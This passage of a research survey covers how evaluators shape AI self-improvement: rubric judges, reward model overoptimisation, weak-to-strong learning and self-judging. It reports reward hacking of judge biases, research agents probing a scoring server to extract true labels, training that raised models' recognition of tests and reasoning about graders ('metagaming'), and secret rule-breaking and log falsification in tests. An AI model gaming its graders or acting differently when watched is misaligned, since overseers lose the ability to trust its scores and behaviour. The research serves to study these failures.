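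The reference answers account for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on direct ratings scored 23.9%, and one trained with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics gave a score of 35.9% when a model wrote them from reference answers, 34.8% when people wrote them, and 32.0% when a model wrote them without reference answers. The expert knowledge in the reference answers was therefore enough, without any rubric, to produce about two-thirds of the best rubrics' gain over direct ratings.

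A later experiment, also from Scale AI, kept the training judge separate from the final graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three much stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

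The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited statements the answer never made, or accepted the right topic in place of the precise claim. These mistakes reduced the model's quality. On HealthBench, the score of the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The share of wrongly credited criteria in medicine rose by about the same amount when the researchers trained models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, though the leading companies' models are larger.

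A better judge could not correct flaws in the rubrics. After a model received medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred it to the original on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and less than 9% was for things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because people can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational and comes from one training run per configuration. The panel members are language models, although on individual criteria they agreed with human experts about as well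 as experts agree with one another.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. In medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score rose while the other fell, because it would shift that judge's whole curve without changing its direction.

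Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to the reward. Each was a bonus of 0.5 for answers with one trait, which was using particular words, offering a blessing, praising themselves or following a set format. They tried each bonus on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started sooner when good answers already tended to have the trait. On instruction-following tasks, the model took 478 steps to exploit self-praise, which at first went with worse answers, but 116 to exploit the favoured words, which went with slightly better ones. A likely reason is that ordinary rewards had already made those words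 more common.

Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for either of the two other biases that the model exploited in medicine, the score ended slightly above 42.8, so the bonus eliminated most of the gain.

Some remedies change the reward as training goes on. Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a shortcut does not earn reward every time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which worked better. Random removal reduced the decline, but with half the criteria left out, the science score still fell 16 points from its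 peak.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a story-writing model on one criterion and added another every 100 steps, always giving the newest criterion half the weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. On one benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. On another, the two methods scored 80.9 and 80.3, so the size of the advantage depends on the grader.

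Varying which criteria count does not help with a quality that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for repairing rubric defects before training begins.

### Reward models learn from choices

The author of a rubric has to put into words what makes an answer good. A reward model needs only people's choices. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to give the chosen answer the higher score. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

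P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

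A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so the training data doesn't show when an answer is good enough. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can get the same scores. A choice also doesn't record how strongly the person felt. If 70% of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether everyone found the two answers nearly equal or the majority loved A and the minority found it useless.

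Preference data also leave out the reasons for each choice. People tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models pick up this preference, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). A person may have chosen a long answer because it included a helpful example, but if people usually choose longer answers, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding length.

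A reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, which training produces in large numbers. As with the company's tests, accuracy on ordinary answers may not carry over to the unusual ones that arise in training. Researchers therefore distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set from the quality of the models trained with it, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes.

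### How optimisation against a reward model goes too far

Before rubric training became common, researchers had already measured how true quality rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people grade every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. This model chose between the two answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and measured how the large model's score changed.

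They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in the true score followed these curves:

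- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data for each method, and this β is not the penalty from the earlier formula. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain fade sooner. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

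With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises d to about 3.16 and lowers the true gain to 0.66. The answer chosen from 60,000 is worse on average than the one chosen from 150, even though the reward model gives it a higher score.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then successfully predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

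Random error alone would not necessarily make quality fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, selecting for high scores still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. If quality and noise have equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score. Because the true score eventually fell, either the noise did not follow a bell curve or the language model had found answers that the reward model systematically overrated.

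Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a test of only two sizes, the larger language model gained less from optimisation but exploited the reward model about as much. Penalising distance from the starting model worked like stopping early, in that it halted the process sooner but gave no better true score at the same distance.

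Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those results, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula has weaker support than the overall shape. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. The effect of scale is less settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists evidence that larger reward models allow less over-optimisation, but also evidence that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards.

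The 2022 experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. More data raises this limit very slowly. In their experiments M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and that 500-fold increase multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

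Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for their smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact curve. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a language model.

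### Why judges reward rare successes unreliably

A loop has most to gain on tasks where good answers are rare, but there even an accurate judge makes mostly wrong acceptances. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. If a fraction q of all answers are good, the fraction of accepted answers that are good is

0.95q / (0.95q + 0.01(1 − q)).

For 100,000 answers, this gives:

| Good answers | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Acceptances that are right |
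|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but as good answers become rarer, it sees more bad answers and so wrongly accepts more of them. For 90% of the answers it accepts in the last row to be good, it could accept only about one in every 9,500 bad answers. Current judges make this mistake far more often, at least on single criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with their panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about 10% of its medical judgements and 20% of its science judgements. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% of both.

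The harm from accepting bad answers depends on whether the mistakes are random. If every bad answer has the same 1% chance of acceptance, each good answer is still far more likely to earn a reward than each bad one. Good answers therefore become more common over many rounds, although most early rewards go to bad answers and progress is erratic.

But suppose the judge always accepts one kind of bad answer, perhaps a confident one with invented references, and this kind makes up 1% of the output. If one answer in a thousand is good, these bad answers are ten times as common as good ones, which the judge accepts only 95% of the time. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, training would eliminate almost all other answers and leave about 16 of these bad answers for every good one.

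A second opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. If a judge accepts 1% of bad answers, requiring two independent acceptances would reduce that to 0.01%, and about 90% of accepted answers would be good even when only one answer in a thousand is. But an answer that exploits a fixed weakness will fool the same judge twice, and a different judge may share the weakness. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical.

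### Ordering evaluators by reliability

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers are at the top, though someone still has to pose the right question. Execution tests, which are reliable but incomplete, come second. Learned judges, including reward models and the models that apply rubrics, come third because their own competence limits them and a system can learn to exploit them. The bottom level is the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, which is the easiest signal to obtain and to game.

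In Chen and colleagues' survey, systems with higher-level evaluators tend to show stronger self-improvement. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, an earlier program-search system that found new mathematical constructions, both use evaluators from the top two levels. Chen and colleagues call this trend a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Their survey does not compare all four kinds of evaluator on the same tasks, so some of the difference in results may come from the tasks. Tasks that suit a proof checker also differ from creative writing in other ways, such as having a precise goal.

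Evaluators at the same level can also differ widely, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did with identical rubrics. A careful judge might even do better than a poor set of tests. For example, it could catch a repair to the bill-splitting function that mishandles refunds, an error the programmer's three tests would miss.

More reliable signals also tend to cover fewer questions. A model can produce a confidence estimate for any question, but a proof checker works only on formal statements. The company could use a proof checker on the bill-splitting function if someone wrote down exactly what the function should do, but it has no equally exact definition of code that is easy to maintain.

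## Capabilities that grow without being scored

The agent's code could become more maintainable even though the company's evaluator does not score maintainability. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to raise one score also changes how it does other things. If these side effects are mostly good, it matters much less that an evaluator cannot measure some capability. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a self-improvement loop can improve only what its evaluator measures, and several experiments support the objection.

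### How shared weights change unscored traits

The result that equal scores leave the odds unchanged assumes that training can set each output's probability separately. Training can't do this in a real model, because the weights that shape the model's coding style on one bug also shape it on others.

Suppose a quarter of the starting model's repairs are clear and the rest are tangled. On half of the company's bugs, both styles pass equally often. On the other half, which involve longer functions, clear repairs pass 20 percentage points more often because the model makes fewer mistakes in them. Suppose also that the model must use the same mix of styles on every bug. Training then responds to the average difference in score, which is 0.10. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a clear repair by exp(0.10/0.1), or about 2.7, so clear repairs rise from 25% to 48%, even on the bugs where both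 styles score the same.

Nobody chose that result. If tangled repairs had the same advantage on the longer functions, clear repairs would fall to 11% on every bug.

Real models fall somewhere between one style for everything and a separate style for each bug. For a small step of ordinary training, the change in an unscored trait U is roughly

change in U ≈ η (∇S · ∇U),

where S is the expected score and η is the size of the step. ∇S lists how much S would rise for a small increase in each weight, and ∇U does the same for U. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In a model with only two weights, ∇S might be (2, 1). A trait with a ∇U of (1, −1) then rises, because 2 − 1 = 1. A trait with (−1, 1) falls, and one with (1, −2) stays the same for the moment. The dot product does for the weights of one model what the covariance in the Price equation does for a population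 of programs.

People choose S when they choose the tests. The link between S and U depends on everything the model learned earlier, and it can change with every step. For example, training might improve clarity for the first thousand steps and then reduce it. The loop would continue unchanged, because its test scores would be the same either way.

Loops that edit programs also have shared parts. In two coding searches by Iacob and colleagues, 83% and 90% of the accepted edits changed code that the coding agent shared with a code-reviewing agent.

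### Scored on walking, tested on jumping

Iacob and colleagues also looked for a useful side effect in an experiment with simulated four-legged robots. An agent reads a one-sentence task description and writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's movements while the robot learns. A fixed program then trains a new robot controller with that formula and grades the controller by a separate standard, so the agent cannot raise its grade by writing a formula that gives high scores.

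During the search, the robots had to walk forward at a set speed. Five searches used plain walking throughout. In five others, the researchers added walking tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path after about 20 evaluations, and tasks with a wider obstacle after about 50. Afterwards, the best agent from each search wrote six reward functions for jumping as high as possible, a task that the search had never scored.

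| Result on jumping | Plain walking | Walking with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the greatest torso height | 0.306 m | 0.365 m |
| Median | 0.302 m | 0.361 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.128 m | 0.053 m |
| Searches that produced a jump (above 0.3494 m) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The obstacles changed only how the search scored walking, but the mean result on jumping was 19% higher. Each controller started from scratch, so no robot carried its walking skill over to jumping. The improvement must therefore be in how the agents wrote reward functions.

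There were only five searches of each kind, so even if the obstacles had made no difference, the two searches without a jump would both have fallen in the plain-walking group 22% of the time. Reward functions that failed to load were counted as a height of zero, so broken programs could explain some of the difference in means, though the medians differ by the same amount. The comparison shows what the obstacles added, but not how much either kind of search improved on its starting agent.

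### Students that outperform their teachers

In the jumping experiment, the search did not score the capability that improved. A model can even improve where its training signal is wrong. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and becomes more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher is wrong, training pushes the student towards the wrong answer, but the student sometimes gives the right one anyway.

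Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. A large model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

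(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% from teachers that were nearly as capable as they were. Students usually recovered only about 10% when they learned to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Reward models are trained on this task, so transfer was weak for the evaluator that a self-improvement loop might need most.

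Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels indicate which of the student's existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it much. A model that has read a great deal of text may already be able to tell a true statement from a false one, and imperfect labels can be enough to show that the task requires this.

But students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. A teacher is therefore likely to pass on a simple, consistent mistake, like that of the judge that always accepts confident answers with invented references.

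Burns and colleagues also warn that the models' pretraining data included human work on similar tasks. Abilities that no human has demonstrated may be harder to bring out.

### AI agents searching for better ways to learn from weak teachers

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion that had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

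Several of the agents' methods relied on the student model's existing knowledge. One compared each of the teacher's labels with the student's own prediction, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, and corrected the labels before training. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough to correct the labels.

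The agents' best method, with no changes except tuning, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, both new subjects. The next method the researchers tried recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The study used both a weak evaluator and a trusted one. The student learned only from the weak teacher's labels, but whenever an agent submitted the student's predictions, a server compared them with the true answers and returned the share of the gap recovered. The agents therefore selected training methods using scores based on the correct answers. They could submit as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects tuning to the test set. The mathematics and coding results are better evidence of real progress.

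The agents also exploited the server. An agent could work out the true label for an example by changing its prediction and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit, but they had predicted none of this. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They were able to because they could inspect the methods as well as the scores.

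### Side effects that nobody wanted

Shared weights can spread bad behaviour as easily as good. In one case, researchers trained a model further on insecure code, and it started behaving badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to the narrow training wearing away the parts of the model that earlier safety training had shaped.

In that case, people supplied the bad examples. A self-improvement loop could produce its own, since a model that discovers how to cheat a test gets rewarded for it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which learning to hack rewards led to broad misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. Such an effect would make an evaluator's errors more serious, because if the company's agent learned to fake repairs, it might also become misaligned on tasks whose evaluators had no errors.

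*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes another unwanted change. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They tested whether each version would deceive people or break rules in secret. In 2.0% of cases, the early version wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The late version did so in 20.6% of cases.

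OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that the run was part of training its o3 model, and that none of the training tasks were alignment tests of this kind. On capability tests, the late version still never remarked that its alignment was being tested, so it had not begun to say this on every test. A broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, did increase on both kinds of test. Metagaming means reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task instead of about the task itself. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in at least one test metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

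OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about the grader often helps a model earn a high reward. If so, training selects for such thinking indirectly. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used to produce real models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

These findings do not show that the model had become broadly malicious. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study on o3. But successful reward hacking had stayed very rare during that part of o3's training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has learned to cheat often.

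Later training, which included safety training, reduced metagaming unevenly. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the larger drop in metagaming means the model stopped reasoning about its graders or stopped writing that reasoning down.

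When training makes a model better at recognising tests as a side effect, its other traits also become harder to measure. Apollo Research experimentally varied how much o3 reasoned about being tested, and found that more of this reasoning made it secretly break rules less often. A model can therefore look better behaved because it has become better at recognising tests.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them reliable?

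Weak-to-strong students seem to draw on abilities they already have. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Their usual measure is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

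pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k measures whether the model can solve the problem at all.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of five of them and no chance of solving the other five.

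| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

Most users would prefer the trained model because they want a correct answer on the first attempt. In a self-improvement loop, the five lost problems matter more, because the loop can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Later rounds would have no correct answers to reinforce on those problems.

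In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given few attempts at each problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

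With that many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the starting model was already quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k for both small and large k, presumably because the stronger model supplied reasoning that the weaker model did not have.

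*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) replicated the main finding on two small models. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the problems that their starting models could solve, and became far more reliable on some of them. The success rate at the first attempt rose from 12% to 96% on a hard graph-colouring puzzle, and from 4% to 28% on a leg-counting puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at the leg-counting puzzle, however, the starting model reached 40% and the trained one 30%.

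*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that the curves fall because the model trains for too long on problems it can already solve, which lowers pass@256 whether or not the model is also learning something new. The researchers therefore looked only at problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of them, including some from a benchmark it had not trained on. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's.

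A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the starting model might have solved some of those problems with another 256 attempts.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides a clearer case, using mazes. Before training, a model that works with images and text solved none of the mazes with at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. After training on mazes with up to five steps and two turns, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes and some mazes longer than any it had trained on. The easier training mazes probably made this possible, since the starting model could solve mazes of about two steps and earn rewards on them.

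Part of the dispute comes from treating reliability and new ability as opposites. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) contrasts the view that training amplifies existing skills with the view that it creates new combinations of them, but a simple calculation shows how amplifying skills could produce new combinations. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely for any ordinary test to detect. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

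*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar middle position, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. The experiments support this for modest open models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result, and they expect more from training in which a model acts over many turns. The leading companies' training runs are larger, and these experiments do not show where the limit is for their models.

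An evaluator doesn't have to have the ability it rewards. Much of that ability comes from the starting model, and training can build on it by combining steps. Scored and unscored tasks use the same skills, so improving performance on one often changes performance on the other.

### Why the side effects are not reliable

A self-improvement loop can produce a capability that its evaluator does not measure. It is much harder for the loop to reward that capability reliably, by preferring versions that have more of it and correcting any decline.

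In the example of the longer functions, clear code became more common because it helped repairs pass. Suppose the company later gives its agent a tool that catches mistakes in tangled code. Tangled repairs now pass as often as clear ones, so the loop no longer selects for clear code. If the agent then finds a way of working that fixes one more bug but makes its code harder to read, the loop will adopt it.

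People can try to choose scored tasks that have good side effects, as Iacob and colleagues did with the obstacles. This gives them some control, but they still need to check whether it worked. The evidence that the obstacles helped with jumping came from measuring jumps. The company could do the same by running five loops with different tests, having programmers assess how maintainable each loop's code is, and keeping the best. It would then select for maintainability directly, though from only five candidates.

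That approach needs someone who can recognise maintainable code, even if nobody can define it well enough to score every repair. If people cannot recognise a capability even in the finished system, they can only assume that it improves along with the score, and they would not notice if it stopped.

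## Systems that judge their own work or train their own judge

Many tasks have no test to run, and people cannot grade thousands of answers an hour. Developers can instead have a model grade its own answers, or let the loop improve a separate judge. Self-grading is not circular if the model recognises sound repairs more reliably than it writes them, because the loop can then select on its judgements.

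### What a model gains from its own judgement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this by how much the judgements improve the model's results. A model writes many answers to a question, and a judge, which may be the same model, scores them. The loop then gives each answer y a weight w(y) that depends on its score. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. If u(y) is the true quality of the answer, which the judge cannot see, the generation–verification gap is

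gap = E[w(y) u(y)] / E[w(y)] − E[u(y)],

where E is the average over the model's answers. The gap is therefore the average quality after weighting minus the average quality before it.

Suppose the company's model writes ten repairs for a bug, and four of them work. It then judges them and accepts five, three of which work. The model misjudged three of the ten repairs, accepting two that fail and rejecting one that works, but its selection still raised the share of working repairs from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

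This is the Price equation again, with the judge's weight in place of the number of copies. The gap equals Cov(w, u) / mean w, which in the example is (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. The gap is positive whenever better answers tend to get more weight, so even an unreliable judge can improve the results.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is one third.

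A positive gap improves the next model only if training reproduces the reweighted answers closely enough. The gain is at least the gap minus any quality lost in training.

### Which models and tasks benefit

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from open models of different sizes and had a model judge each answer once. The table shows the change in accuracy on school mathematics, in percentage points, after the judge filtered the Qwen-2 models' answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

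| Model that wrote the answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

Larger judges generally helped more, but larger writers were harder to help, presumably because their remaining mistakes were less obvious. The two smallest judges made the largest model's results worse, which suggests that supervising a strong model with a weak one may do harm.

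When models judged themselves, the gain did not grow steadily with model size. The relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but only for some methods of asking for a judgement. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly all of these methods, though the one in the table is an exception. Song and colleagues also reported each method at its best threshold for accepting answers, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

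The gain from self-judging also depended on the task. The Qwen-2 models answered 7% to 41% of trivia questions correctly, and judging their own answers never raised that score by as much as one percentage point. Checking a trivia answer, such as who wrote a book, takes the same knowledge as producing it.

The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, and its own judgement raised this to about 26%. The smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is easy to verify, and a short program could check these grids without error, but the smaller models could not.

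### Why repeated rounds stall

If one round of self-judging helps, developers could train the model on the accepted answers and repeat the process. Song and colleagues tried this on school mathematics, and the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size tested.

The company's example shows how this can happen. The judge accepted three of the four working repairs and two of the six broken ones. If its mistakes were random, every round would multiply the odds of a working repair by 0.75 / 0.33, or 2.25, and the share of working repairs would rise from 40% to 60%, 77% and 88%. But if the judge always accepts the same two broken repairs, then after one round the model writes only repairs that the judge accepts, and they all get the same weight. The gap is then zero, and the share stays at 60%.

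The measurements fit this explanation. After more rounds, models were more likely to be right on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

Scores from different ways of asking the same model for a judgement were only weakly correlated. Keeping only the answers that passed several of these checks improved the results in nearly every case. This can delay the stall, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the checks share.

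In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to predict where a self-improvement loop will stall. They assume that improvement comes from the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions, and they fit this account to training curves to estimate the model's limit. In a much simpler version of the idea, if a model gains 8 points, then 4, then 2, and the gains keep halving, its total gain will approach 16 points.

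Sun and colleagues measure both abilities by the model's uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its answers a high probability. They compare its uncertainty about ordinary answers with its uncertainty about the best answers it can pick from several. A model that is confidently wrong would look capable on this measure, so the predicted limit is not necessarily a limit on accuracy. They also find that a small amount of outside data leads to about the same final result regardless of when developers add it.

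### Training without an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google and Harvard measured how much a model loses by relying on its own judgement instead of correct answers. They used puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who is who from their statements. They trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

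Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. Training then made the accepted solutions more likely than the rejected ones.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Its own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Its own verdicts, with revision after feedback | 42.2% |
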